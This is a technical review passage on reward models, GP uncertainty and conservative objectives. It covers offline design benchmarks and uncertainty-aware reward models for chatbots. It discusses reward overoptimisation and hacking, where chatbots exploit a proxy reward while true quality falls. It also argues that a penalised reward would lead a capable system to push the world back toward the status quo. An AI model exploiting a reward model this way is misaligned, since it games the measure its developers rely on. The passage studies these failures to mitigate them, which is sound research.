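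| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 1.60 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 141 |

For large ℓ the peak is roughly ℓ from the origin and its height is about 0.6ℓ. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues, 2022) describes how, with a Gaussian kernel and no noise, the mean tends to the polynomial that passes through the data as ℓ grows without limit. For two examples this polynomial is a straight line, so the GP extrapolates just as the simplest ReLU network does. The required κ grows roughly as √2 ℓ² because the model becomes almost certain of the line. A larger prior standard deviation would lower the required κ in proportion.

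A short length scale avoids this but makes the model uninformative away from its examples. Two random points in a unit cube with D dimensions have an average squared distance of D/6, so in 24 dimensions they are typically about 2 apart. With ℓ = 0.5, the kernel value between them is about 0.0003. Hvarfner and colleagues found that even 5,000 evenly spread points in 24 dimensions were practically independent under this kernel. The mean is then a flat default with a narrow bump at each example. Its peak is in the right place, but nearly all new candidates get the same score.

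For two random points in 1,000 dimensions to have a correlation of one half, the length scale must be about 11. An optimiser can then follow a trend for about 11 units before the reward turns down, which is almost the distance between two random points.

The data may not determine the distance at which the reward reverts to its default. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, fitted a single length scale by maximum likelihood in 1,000 dimensions. The length scale stayed at its starting value, a common software default of about 0.69, because all the kernel values were so close to zero that the gradient vanished. A prior that favours long length scales solves this numerical problem, but when they gave the model a single observation, the fitted value was the one the prior most favoured. In such cases, the modeller's choice or a software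 default sets the distance.

Giving each input its own length scale may not solve the problem. The model could use short length scales for the inputs that matter and long ones for the rest, but Hvarfner and colleagues warn that very long length scales send the search to the boundary along the inputs the model treats as irrelevant. The model's uncertainty there is low because changing an irrelevant input hardly changes the distance. A long length scale for z would assume that changing z is harmless, but z is zero in both examples, so nothing in the data supports that assumption.

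Optimisation with GPs nevertheless works well on many problems with hundreds of inputs. Papenmeier and colleagues credit much of the success at around 1,000 dimensions to local search rather than to a well-fitted model. Successful programs generate many of their candidates by changing about 20 coordinates of the best inputs found so far, so the search stays near the data. Another approach aims to avoid the dilemma by applying the GP to features learned by a deep network. Liu and colleagues cite poor generalisation in high dimensions as the reason for this approach, which risks feature collapse.

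### Penalising the unfamiliar changes the goal

Even a perfectly tuned model of this kind has a more basic problem. The reward model was supposed to capture what people want, and people don't want every new thing to count as bad. With a low default or an uncertainty penalty, the system would count even a cure for ageing as bad, because it would look unlike anything in the training data. Taking the worst case over many plausible reward functions has the same effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their cautious robot avoids lava but would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

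The distortion could also give a system a reason to keep the world as it is. Suppose the irrelevant input z drifts from 0 to 1 by itself. The predicted reward at x = 1 falls from 1 to 0.61, although nothing that people care about has changed. With an LCB and κ = 1, it falls from 1 to −0.19. A system that maximises this score would give up much real value to push z back to 0. If z stands for technology, customs or the climate, a capable system might work to prevent changes that people would welcome.

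One reply is that a low default is often accurate. Most arrangements of the world that nobody has seen would be bad for people, so it is reasonable to expect a low reward from a random strange outcome. This argument justifies the default better than the penalty, which lowers the score below the expected reward. Hahami and colleagues answer that their penalty follows from a robust objective and isn't ad hoc. But they also show that a standard Bayesian derivation gives μ + v/(2β), which is a bonus for uncertainty. The sign depends on whether one plans against an adversary, and that choice can't be settled mathematically. They add that the penalty is only useful if the variance tracks the model's epistemic uncertainty.

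A more practical response is to ask people. If the system can describe an unfamiliar outcome and get a label for it, the variance falls and so does the penalty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions to the designer with a penalty on variance. While its agent was still unsure of the true reward, it took very safe routes that earned much less. The reward lost to caution should therefore shrink as answers come in, at least for outcomes that people can judge in advance, which may not include changes that would transform society.

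The robot's default also depends on the reference point for its rewards. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured rewards relative to the starting state, a very uncertain robot tended to stay where it was, which is a pure bias towards the status quo. If rewards are measured relative to typical behaviour in training, the robot instead falls back on that behaviour, which is less rigid but still conservative.

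A related proposal is to penalise unusual behaviour rather than unusual outcomes. Chatbot developers often do this by limiting how far the trained system's choices diverge from those of an earlier version. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends using the chi-squared divergence to compare how often the two systems reach each situation and take each action there. This reportedly prevents overoptimisation better than the usual method. However, a system still receives a large penalty for creating a situation its predecessor never reached, so the measure discourages new outcomes, including good ones.

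I find the objection convincing for systems that would act on a large scale without supervision. It is much less convincing when someone uses a reward model to choose among protein sequences or chatbot answers, because missing a brilliant but strange candidate does little harm and people can test a few strange ones separately.

### Errors close to the data

Reverting to a default doesn't correct mistakes near the training data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) gives an example in which several reward models, trained on human judgements of helpfulness, all gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Because the reply was ordinary text from a language model, a distance-aware model would probably have treated it as close to the training data and applied almost no penalty.

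An LCB can even make such an error more attractive. Suppose the label at x = 1 is wrong and the true reward there is 0.2. With κ above 0.90, the LCB has its maximum at the mislabelled example, where the noise-free model has zero uncertainty. Adding a noise term averages out random errors. But if human judges consistently overrate long answers, neighbouring examples share the error, and more data of the same kind reduces the model's uncertainty without correcting the error.

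## Results from design optimisation and offline control

Offline model-based optimisation is the problem of finding a better design using only a fixed set of measurements. A materials laboratory, for example, may have records of thousands of compounds but no budget for trial and error. The usual method fits a network to the recorded designs and scores, then searches for the input with the highest predicted score. Nobody measures anything new until the search has finished. Measuring the designs it returns then shows directly whether they score as highly as the network predicted.

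### Design-Bench

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) is a public benchmark of eight such problems. In two of them, the design is a short DNA sequence and the score is how strongly a particular protein binds to it. In others, the design is the limb sizes and positions of a simulated four-legged robot (Ant or D'Kitty), the chemical formula of a superconductor that works at a high temperature, or the layer settings of an image classifier. In most tasks, the researchers withheld the best designs from the training data, including the top half of the eight-letter DNA sequences and the top 40% of the robot bodies, so that a search could find better designs than those it was trained on.

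Each method returns 128 designs. The best score shows what a laboratory could gain by testing all of them, while the median score is a better guide to whether a high predicted score can be trusted. On the benchmark's scale, the worst design in the full dataset, including hidden designs, scores 0 and the best scores 1.

The table compares three methods. Plain gradient ascent starts from the 128 best training designs and takes 200 steps to raise the score an ordinary network gives them. Bayesian optimisation uses a GP to choose designs. The third method, from *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), trains the network to give lower scores to inputs that gradient ascent finds. The medians for Hopper, a task in which the design is a robot's controller, also come from that paper.

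| Task | Best training design | Gradient ascent (best / median) | Bayesian optimisation (best / median) | Conservative model (best / median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 / 0.134 | 0.819 / 0.567 | 0.944 / 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 / 0.509 | 0.896 / 0.883 | 0.949 / 0.885 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 / 0.476 | 0.402 / 0.300 | 0.439 / 0.386 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 / 0.609 | 0.798 / 0.439 | 0.973 / 0.497 |
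| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.657 / 0.474 | 0.652 / 0.467 | 0.730 / 0.465 |
| Image classifier | 0.436 | 0.433 / 0.433 | 1.079 / 0.544 | 0.459 / 0.287 |
| Hopper | 1.0 | 1.035 / 0.092 | 0.550 / 0.343 | 2.056 / 0.375 |

On Ant, the ordinary network learned a false peak. Ascent started from the best known bodies, but the best of its 128 results scored about half as much as the best starting body. On D'Kitty, the median fell from near 0.88 to 0.509.

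Ascent did much better on the DNA and superconductor tasks. There are only about 65,000 DNA sequences of eight letters, and half of them are in the training set, so a search can't stray far from the data. In their review of the field, *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) consider the DNA tasks too constrained to separate good methods from simple ones. They also distrust the superconductor scores. Nobody synthesised the proposed materials. Instead, a second model, trained on the full dataset, scored them, and a search may exploit that model's errors too.

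### How the benchmark used its Gaussian process

The GP in Design-Bench only proposed designs. A separately trained network scored them in place of real measurements, so the network's overestimates could still mislead the search. The GP also chose its proposals by expected improvement, which favours uncertain designs, whereas an LCB penalises them. Favouring uncertainty makes sense when new measurements can correct bad guesses, but the offline setting has no new measurements. The results therefore don't show whether designs at the peak of a GP's own mean or LCB are actually good.

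The results suggest that the search stayed close to its training designs. On both DNA tasks and both robot bodies, its median score was within 0.002 of the best training design's. This fits the bound by Hvarfner and colleagues on how far expected improvement moves from the best input. The batch still contained some real improvements, including an image classifier more accurate than any in the full dataset.

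Other kernels have done better than the RBF kernel in offline design. Kim and colleagues cite work in which the kernel of an infinitely wide neural network outperformed it, and other work that builds a kernel from a language model pretrained on biological sequences. The first result seems to count against the idea that reversion is what matters, because predictions made with an infinitely wide ReLU network's kernel can grow without limit away from the data. But the RBF kernel may have done worse because, when applied to raw inputs in high dimensions, it can treat nearly all designs as unrelated.

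None of the scores in the table comes from SNGP, DUE or another network with a GP output layer. Kim and colleagues write that offline design research has paid comparatively little attention to Bayesian estimates of uncertainty. They recommend deep kernels for future work, and point to successes in designing biological sequences over several rounds of measurement. They also complain that you can't tell from benchmark scores whether a gain came from the model, the search or luck. A fair test of a distance-aware network would keep the starting designs, step size and number of steps fixed, and change only the output layer and the constraint on the extractor.

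### Training the score down

Conservative objective models, or COMs, leave the architecture alone and change the training loss. During training, the method repeatedly takes a recorded design x and climbs 50 steps uphill on the current score to reach a new input x_T. It then minimises

½ · average of (f(x) − y)² + α · (average of f(x_T) − average of f(x)).

The first term fits the labels. The second lowers the scores of designs reached by ascent and raises those of the recorded designs, which keeps the model from underrating everything. This resembles the adversarial training that produced Zeng and colleagues' most robust ensemble.

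α is hard to choose by hand because its effect depends on the scale of the labels. Trabucco and colleagues rescale the labels to a standard deviation of 1 and adjust α automatically to keep the gap between the two averages below a limit τ. For continuous designs they use τ = 0.5, which lets ascent raise the average prediction by up to half a standard deviation. The method therefore limits optimistic predictions without forcing the predicted peak to lie on the training data.

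The running example, with label 0 at x = 0 and label 1 at x = 1, shows why the method needs a flexible network. Suppose the model is a straight line, f(x) = a + bx. Ascent moves every input by kb, where k is the step size times the number of steps. If training treats these new inputs as fixed while it updates the weights, it settles at

b = 1 / (1 + 4αk).

With αk = 1, the slope is 0.2. The line now predicts 0.4 and 0.6 at the two examples, and 2.4 at x = 10. The penalty worsens the fit and lowers the predicted reward, but the maximum is still at the edge of the search range.

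A flexible network can keep its slope between the examples and bend down after x = 1. But the penalty applies only to inputs that gradient ascent reaches during training, and a ReLU network's final slope beyond them is still arbitrary. COMs therefore use the same number of ascent steps, 50, in training and in the search for the final design. An RBF or GP output returns to its default away from the data in every direction in feature space, regardless of the search used later. But it needs a meaningful distance and a length scale, while COMs find the dangerous directions by following the gradient.

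Trabucco and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the average predicted score of the inputs that ascent reaches is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and Lipschitz limits on both the true and the learned function. Because the guarantee holds only on average, the network may still overestimate some inputs, and an optimiser that picks the highest of many predictions will tend to pick those.

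In the experiments, plain ascent often reached good designs and then got worse, and there was no way to know when to stop without measuring the designs. COMs held their performance as the search went on. They also needed fewer measurements to find a good design. On Hopper, they came close to their best result with 55 tests, while the plain network needed about twice as many to reach its own best, which was lower. In one ablation, a higher τ made the search more stable, which is puzzling because a higher τ permits more optimism.

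Kim and colleagues describe a reinterpretation of the second term as the loss for training an energy-based model, a network that learns which inputs are typical of the data. A single network's output then has to reflect both how good a design is and how typical it is. A later variant uses two networks, so it can show how much of a low score comes from unfamiliarity.

### Pulling optimised designs towards the average

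Another method aims to revert to the mean of the data. As Kim and colleagues describe it, Qi and colleagues (2022) treat offline design as domain adaptation, in which a model trained on one kind of input has to work on another. The recorded designs are one domain and the optimised designs are the other. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two apart, and an extra loss term trains the model to give mediocre scores to designs that differ a lot from the data.

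If the extractor gives both groups exactly the same distribution of features, any output layer must give them the same average score. For a model that fits its labels well, this is roughly the average label, which is 0.5 in the running example. A GP with its default at the average label also reverts to this value, but in a nearly opposite way. SNGP and DUE try to keep unfamiliar inputs apart in feature space, while invariant representations bring them together. This would make it hard for a detector based on feature density to identify unfamiliar inputs. Invariant representations also control only the average score, so one strange design could still receive the features of an excellent one.

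Normalised maximum likelihood, which the review also covers, tries out several possible scores for each candidate design and trains a separate model on each pairing of design and score. If the candidate closely resembles a recorded design, only scores near the recorded one fit well. If it is very unfamiliar, a flexible network can fit almost any score, so all the possible scores remain about equally likely and the predicted average moves to the middle of the range. What counts as unfamiliar therefore depends on the model's flexibility, and nobody has to choose a distance. The method requires extra training for every candidate the search considers.

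Another approach leaves the score unchanged and trains a classifier to distinguish recorded designs from optimised ones. It stops the ascent when the classifier can tell them apart too easily.

### The cost of staying near the data

All these methods face a conflict between staying close to the data and searching beyond it. Trabucco and colleagues point out in the Design-Bench paper that the best designs usually lie in the tail of the data's distribution, so a search that stays extremely close to typical designs may miss them. But when they drew 3,200 designs uniformly from the whole design space in several tasks, these generally scored lower than the designs in the dataset. This supports a low default for a random unfamiliar design, but not necessarily for the designs an optimiser should be looking for, which are not random.

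A search can find a design better than any in its training data by recombining parts. If a design's score is the sum of contributions from separate parts, and the data contain a good version of each part, the best design combines the good versions, even if that combination is not in the data. An RBF kernel on the whole design handles this case badly.

Suppose the data contain an original design with label 0, and n designs with one improvement each and label 1. Each improvement moves the design by one unit in its own direction, and a design with m improvements has a true value of m. We fit a GP with default 0, no noise and the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2). With a = exp(−1/2), the weights are 1/(1 − a²) for each improved design and −na/(1 − a²) for the original.

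A design with m improvements has kernel value a^m with the original. Its kernel value is a^(m−1) with each training design whose improvement it includes, and a^(m+1) with each of the others. Adding up the weighted values gives a prediction of

m · exp(−(m − 1)/2).

The model's predicted score is 1 for one improvement, 1.21 for two, 1.10 for three and 0.89 for four. For ten, it is 0.11, although the true score is 10. Among these combinations, the predicted score is highest for two improvements. A lower confidence bound (LCB) would favour familiar designs even more strongly.

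A kernel that is a sum of RBFs, one for each part, avoids this problem. The model can then only produce scores that are sums over parts, and it predicts exactly m. Each part's contribution still reverts to its default if that part takes an unfamiliar value. Kim and colleagues describe functional graphical models, which are meant to discover such a structure from the data. If the structure is wrong, the overestimates return, because two improvements that clash would still get the sum of their separate scores. Robot bodies probably have such interactions. In D'Kitty, a small change in the angle of one front leg, with everything else fixed, can ruin the robot's performance.

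The benchmark gives a rough measure of the gains lost to conservative training. On superconductors, COMs improved on the best training design by 0.039, compared with 0.118 for plain ascent. On eight-letter DNA, where a lookup table supplies every true score, the median design from COMs beat the best training design by 0.058, compared with 0.170 for plain ascent. Conservative training thus kept about a third of the gain on both tasks. On Ant, it prevented a large loss: the best design from COMs scored 0.379 above the best training design, while the best from plain ascent scored 0.272 below it. Without new measurements, a designer can't reliably tell whether the peak of an ordinary model is a real improvement, as it was on the first two tasks, or an error, as it was on Ant.

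### Controllers from old training runs

In Hopper, an offline design task, each design is the 5,126 weights of a small network that controls a hopping robot, and its score is the total reward the robot collects in a simulation. The dataset contains 3,200 controllers that the researchers saved during 32 training runs. They hid none of them, so the best known controller scores 1.0.

The best of the 128 controllers produced with COMs scored 2.056 on average, twice as much as the best controller in the training data, but the median scored only 0.375. A developer who could test all 128 would gain much from the method, but one who had to deploy a controller untested would do better to reuse the best one from the training data. Maximising the worst-case function f_low would also select that controller, because f_low peaks at the best training input.

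The distance between two controllers' weights is also a poor measure of how differently they behave. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged but can put the new weights far from the old ones. A GP on the raw weights could therefore treat a controller that behaves exactly like the best one as unfamiliar. A better distance would compare what two controllers do in the same situations, but the dataset records only weights and total rewards.

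Most offline reinforcement learning has richer records, which show the action taken at each step and the reward that followed. Trabucco and colleagues took the idea for COMs from conservative Q-learning, a method for such data that lowers the estimated value of actions the agent would choose and raises that of recorded ones. This conservative loss is compatible with deep radial-basis value functions, whose centroids can drift to untried actions and keep values that no data support. The loss could in principle lower those values.

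### Where the score has to be right

Good average accuracy is not enough for offline optimisation, even in theory. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs of this. One proof concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A model can learn to predict these functions well on average from a reasonable number of samples, and an algorithm that can query a function at any input can find its minimum quickly. Yet no algorithm that sees only samples can guarantee a value much less than 1/2 above the minimum, because the minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the inputs and the samples almost never reveal the part of the grouping that matters.

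Qian and colleagues then prove that accuracy along the optimiser's own path is enough in three settings, including gradient descent on a convex function. Suppose the search region has diameter D, the true gradient is never longer than G, and the learned gradient is wrong by at most ζ at every point the search visits. After T steps, the result is within

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the optimum. With D = G = 1, ζ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, this is 0.111. Further steps shrink only the first term, so the bound can't fall below 0.1.

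This condition is hard to check because the learned function determines the path. It also shows a drawback of reversion. In the GP version of the running example, ascent stops at x ≈ 1.35, where the predicted slope is zero. If the true reward keeps rising with slope 1, the gradient error there is 1, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. A reverting model makes this error by design, because the data can't establish whether the rise continues.

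The researchers' method, UGTL, links recorded designs into sequences of gradual improvement. It chooses the links using a learned gradient that accounts for uncertainty, then trains a diffusion model on the sequences to generate new designs. UGTL's average rank was 3.1 among 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. Three older methods also improved in almost every case when given UGTL's sequences. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from learning plausible routes through the data rather than from a better score function.

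Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, measure success by ranking instead. They define error as the probability that a model ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. They prove an upper bound on this error that grows with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the training data, and conclude that no offline method can avoid overoptimism when that distance is large. A growing upper bound doesn't prove this by itself, though the impossibility proofs that Qian and colleagues review do show that some problems can't be solved offline.

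Lyu and colleagues also ran a direct test on a two-dimensional function with three peaks, training models only on the worst 60% of the sampled points. They compared nearly optimal designs with worse ones from an increasingly wide zone around the data. As the zone widened, ranking errors became more frequent for all three training methods, as one would expect if the models overrate bad designs far from the data.

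Their method, distribution-aware ranking (DAR), trains a network to score the top fifth of the recorded designs above the rest by a fixed margin. As with human preferences, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, so DAR fixes the constant by subtracting the average score of the training designs. It also divides by the standard deviation of those scores so that the usual step sizes work.

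The next table compares the best of 128 designs from DAR with the 2022 results and two strong methods from 2025, RaM and ROOT. RaM also learns rankings, and ROOT learns to transform poor designs into good ones.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent, 2022 | 0.293 | 0.874 | 0.518 | 0.977 | 0.657 |
| COMs, 2022 | 0.944 | 0.949 | 0.439 | 0.973 | 0.730 |
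| RaM | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.514 | 0.982 | 0.675 |
| ROOT | 0.958 | 0.967 | 0.451 | 0.977 | 0.652 |
| DAR | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.506 | 0.988 | 0.686 |

The newer methods have added little to the scores that COMs reached on the robot bodies. On superconductors, RaM and DAR recovered most of the score that COMs had lost, but ROOT recovered little, and plain ascent still scores highest. DAR uses an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers, so its strong results show that a search with a limited number of steps can find good designs without a reverting architecture. But they don't show that the network's global maximum is a good design, because the search never had to reach it.

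## Results from language-model reward models

None of the Design-Bench scores above came from a network with a Gaussian-process (GP) output layer, but researchers have built such a network as a reward model for a chatbot. Reward overoptimisation is also best documented in chatbots. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against small reward models and used a stronger "gold" reward model to stand in for human judges. According to Hahami and colleagues' summary, the small model's score kept improving as training went on, while the gold score eventually fell.

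### A Gaussian-process layer on Llama

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B the random-cosine output layer of SNGP. The input is a prompt followed by two answers, and the output g is the predicted difference in reward between them. They chose pairs because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant cancels in the difference.

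The features are the 4,096 numbers that Llama computes at the last token of this input. The output layer passes them through 4,096 random cosines to get a vector φ, and the model divides g by

u = √(1 + 10 φᵀΣφ),

where Σ is the posterior covariance of the output weights. This u is the uncertainty score. It equals 1 where the training data leave no doubt and grows with the posterior variance.

This network does very little to preserve distances between inputs. It applies spectral normalisation, with a bound of 1, only to a linear layer in the last of Llama's 32 decoder blocks. Nothing limits how much the other blocks stretch or shrink differences between inputs, so the GP layer measures distance in whatever feature space training produces, and feature collapse remains possible.

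The GP layer lowered accuracy only slightly. Xu and colleagues trained the model on 6,766 human comparisons, each presented in both orders. It picked the preferred answer in 79.3% of held-out comparisons, against 80.1% for the same network with a linear output. The GP model scored 87.3% against 87.7% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, and 68.0% against 68.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model notices small content errors despite attractive style. Its uncertainty score was higher on these two public tests than on data like the training set, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose.

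Even so, the public tests were only mildly unfamiliar on the model's own scale. Only 2% of the pairs in either test had a u above 1.45, while u far from all the data would be roughly 3.6 or more. To get that bound, note that the average posterior variance far from the data is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ divided by 4,096. Each of the 13,532 ordered comparisons adds at most about 1/4 to the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹, so this average variance is 1.2 or more.

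### A second opinion instead of a penalty

When u exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The table shows the accuracy of this system and of one that sends the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Threshold on u | RewardBench, share sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent | RM-Bench, share sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
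| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None sent | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All sent | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

At the lowest threshold, sending uncertain pairs to the judge achieved 86% of the improvement possible with the judge on RewardBench, compared with 36% for random pairs. On RM-Bench, it achieved 69%, compared with 45%. The uncertain pairs were also harder for the judge. When about a quarter of RewardBench was sent to the judge, the whole evaluation took 540 seconds, compared with 361 seconds for random pairs.

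Xu and colleagues then used the system to train a chatbot, another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on about 19,000 prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward was its average predicted advantage over the other three. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests on which an AI judge compares the chatbot with an older GPT-4, the chatbot's win rate was 24.5% before this training and 28.1% after training without DeepSeek-R1. It was 28.5% when DeepSeek-R1 judged 17.5% of the pairs, chosen at random, and 29.8% when it judged the 18.3% that were most uncertain. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the three trained chatbots may be equally good. They ranked in the same order on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, with win rates of 25.4%, 26.0% and 26.5%. The training made only one pass through the prompts, and every trained version scored higher than the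 original chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the GP layer would prevent overoptimisation in a longer run.

This design never penalises an answer for uncertainty. For pairs below the threshold, dividing by u shrinks the predicted difference towards zero, whichever answer it favours. If an answer's features lay far from all the data, u would be well above the threshold, so DeepSeek-R1 would compare that answer with the other three, and the answer's reward would depend on those judgements. Without DeepSeek-R1 as a judge, the predicted differences would shrink towards zero, and the default would in effect be the chatbot's own current average, which rises as the chatbot improves. A lower confidence bound (LCB) would place the unfamiliar answer below the others, but a model of pairs can't supply one directly, because a high u doesn't show which of the two answers is unfamiliar.

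### Subtracting a distance from the reward

Scoring one answer at a time avoids that problem. A Bayesian last layer, like the one Kristiadi and colleagues added to classifiers, puts a Gaussian distribution with mean w and covariance Σ over the output weights, so the reward for features h has mean wᵀh and variance hᵀΣh. Hahami and colleagues favour this construction because the reward's distribution is exactly Gaussian and takes only one pass through the network to compute. An ensemble of five reward models, by comparison, estimates the variance with a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical and gives no evidence about the quality of the resulting answers. Unlike a GP with an RBF kernel, a Bayesian last layer has a mean that is linear in h, so it doesn't revert to a default away from the training data. Its variance is also the same at h and −h, even if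 all the training data lie near h.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, did test a distance penalty on trained chatbots. Their reward model, InfoRM, passes its features through a noisy intermediate layer. Training penalises any information about the text that this layer carries beyond what it needs to predict people's preferences. If s is the output of this layer, the method subtracts from the reward a multiple γ of the Mahalanobis distance

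D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and C are the mean and covariance of s over a set of reference answers. As in DDU, a deviation counts for more in directions where the reference answers hardly vary.

This penalty closely resembles the LCB from a Bayesian last layer. In linear regression with unit noise on N examples, whose features are centred at zero and have covariance C, the posterior covariance of the weights is roughly C⁻¹/N. The standard deviation of the prediction at s is then about D(s)/√N, so subtracting γD(s) amounts to subtracting κ = γ√N standard deviations. But InfoRM's reference answers come from the chatbot before reward training, not from the reward model's training data. The penalty therefore measures how much the chatbot has changed, which is a good substitute for unfamiliarity only if the reference answers resemble the answers in that training data.

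Miao and colleagues trained four language models of seven or eight billion weights and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original chatbots. With a standard reward model, the win rate rose and then fell markedly. InfoRM without the penalty prevented the fall on requests for help, but some of the fall remained on prompts that test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Adding the penalty removed most of what remained. For Llama2-7B, the version with the penalty beat the version without it on 39.2% of the harmful prompts and lost on 16.3%. On requests for help, where there was less to correct, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%. This version also beat InfoRM with the usual KL penalty, which compares probabilities word by word, by 57.0% to 13.0% on requests for help and by 30.0% to 24.2% on harmful prompts.

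Measured by this distance, answers that GPT-4 flagged as excessively cautious, off the point or repetitive lay far from the reference answers in InfoRM's intermediate layer. In the features of a standard reward model, outliers were not reliably bad answers. Even in InfoRM's layer, Euclidean and cosine distance did not clearly separate the bad answers. An RBF kernel with a single length scale uses Euclidean distance, so this result is evidence against applying one to such features without modification. Since GPT-4 both flagged the bad answers and judged the winners, neither measure would detect flaws that GPT-4 overlooks.

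### Penalising surprise

*From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers and uses its error on a new answer as the penalty, so the method needs no explicit distance. The tests used best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a question and the system returns the one with the highest score. The questions had known solutions, so the researchers could measure true quality without a judge.

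They trained the small network only on answers to school maths problems (GSM8K), then tested it on new problems of the same kind, harder maths problems (MATH-500) and reasoning tasks outside mathematics (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Score used to choose | School maths (best N / 512) | Harder maths (best N / 512) | Other reasoning (best N / 512) |
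| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

When the system chose from 512 answers to the unfamiliar reasoning tasks by reward alone, fewer than one in 50 of its choices were correct. The penalty improved results on every set, but on the two unfamiliar sets the system did best when it ignored the reward and picked the least surprising answer. The reward model's errors there were evidently too large for this amount of penalty to offset. A fixed penalty weight can suit both familiar and unfamiliar questions only if the penalty grows in step with the reward model's actual errors.

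Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, while the penalised score ranked it 996th. The researchers attribute the penalty to the answer's missing final line, which the instructions required. Preferring answers in the usual format helps on tests with a fixed format, but it is not the same as detecting bad reasoning.

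Prediction error also has the weakness that it rises on strange inputs only if the small network generalises badly. When the researchers used a larger network that matched the features more closely, accuracy at N = 512 was between 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller networks. They suggest that the larger network had become too good at predicting unfamiliar features. A GP's variance avoids this problem because it rises with distance in feature space by construction, however well the model fits.

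### Near the data but uncertain or wrong

Penalties of this type assume that a reward model is more reliable on answers close to its training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case in which two measures of reliability gave opposite results. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-weight chatbot on recorded comparisons, with increasing pressure to stay close to the original model. With more pressure, the answers moved closer to the reward models' training data, and the cosine distance between their features and the average training features fell from about 0.175 to 0.163. But the standard deviation across an ensemble of three reward models rose across the three versions, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. When Sahoo and colleagues trained the chatbots further to raise the ensemble's average score, their measure of damage from overoptimisation was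 also higher for the versions trained under more pressure, at 31, 43 and 146.

This is weak evidence that caution backfires. Three numbers fall in ascending order by chance one time in six. The damage measure counts only the moments when the reward had improved proportionally more than true accuracy. For most of the training the reverse was true, and at one point the difference reached minus three million, which suggests division by a starting value close to zero. The paper attributes the damage to answers that left the reward model's training distribution, although its measurements show them moving closer. Distance from an average is also a poor measure of familiarity, since there may be no data near the average.

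The conflict between the two signals is still a problem for anyone who has to choose one. A penalty on distance would have favoured the most conservative chatbot, while a penalty on ensemble disagreement would have favoured the least conservative.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues report better evidence of trouble near the training data in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They tested a reward model for summaries by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. The model's confidence in a comparison depends on the difference between the scores it gives the two summaries. When the summaries were slightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. When they were heavily garbled, confidence dropped too, and it matched accuracy better than it had on the original summaries.

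The scores of very strange texts may revert to a constant, as Kang and colleagues observed for the outputs of other networks. This could explain why the reward model's confidence closely matches its accuracy far from the training data. When two summaries get equal scores, the confidence is 50%. LeVine and colleagues doubt that the human preferences still apply to heavily garbled summaries. If they don't, accuracy is also 50%, and the match is not evidence of the reward model's quality.

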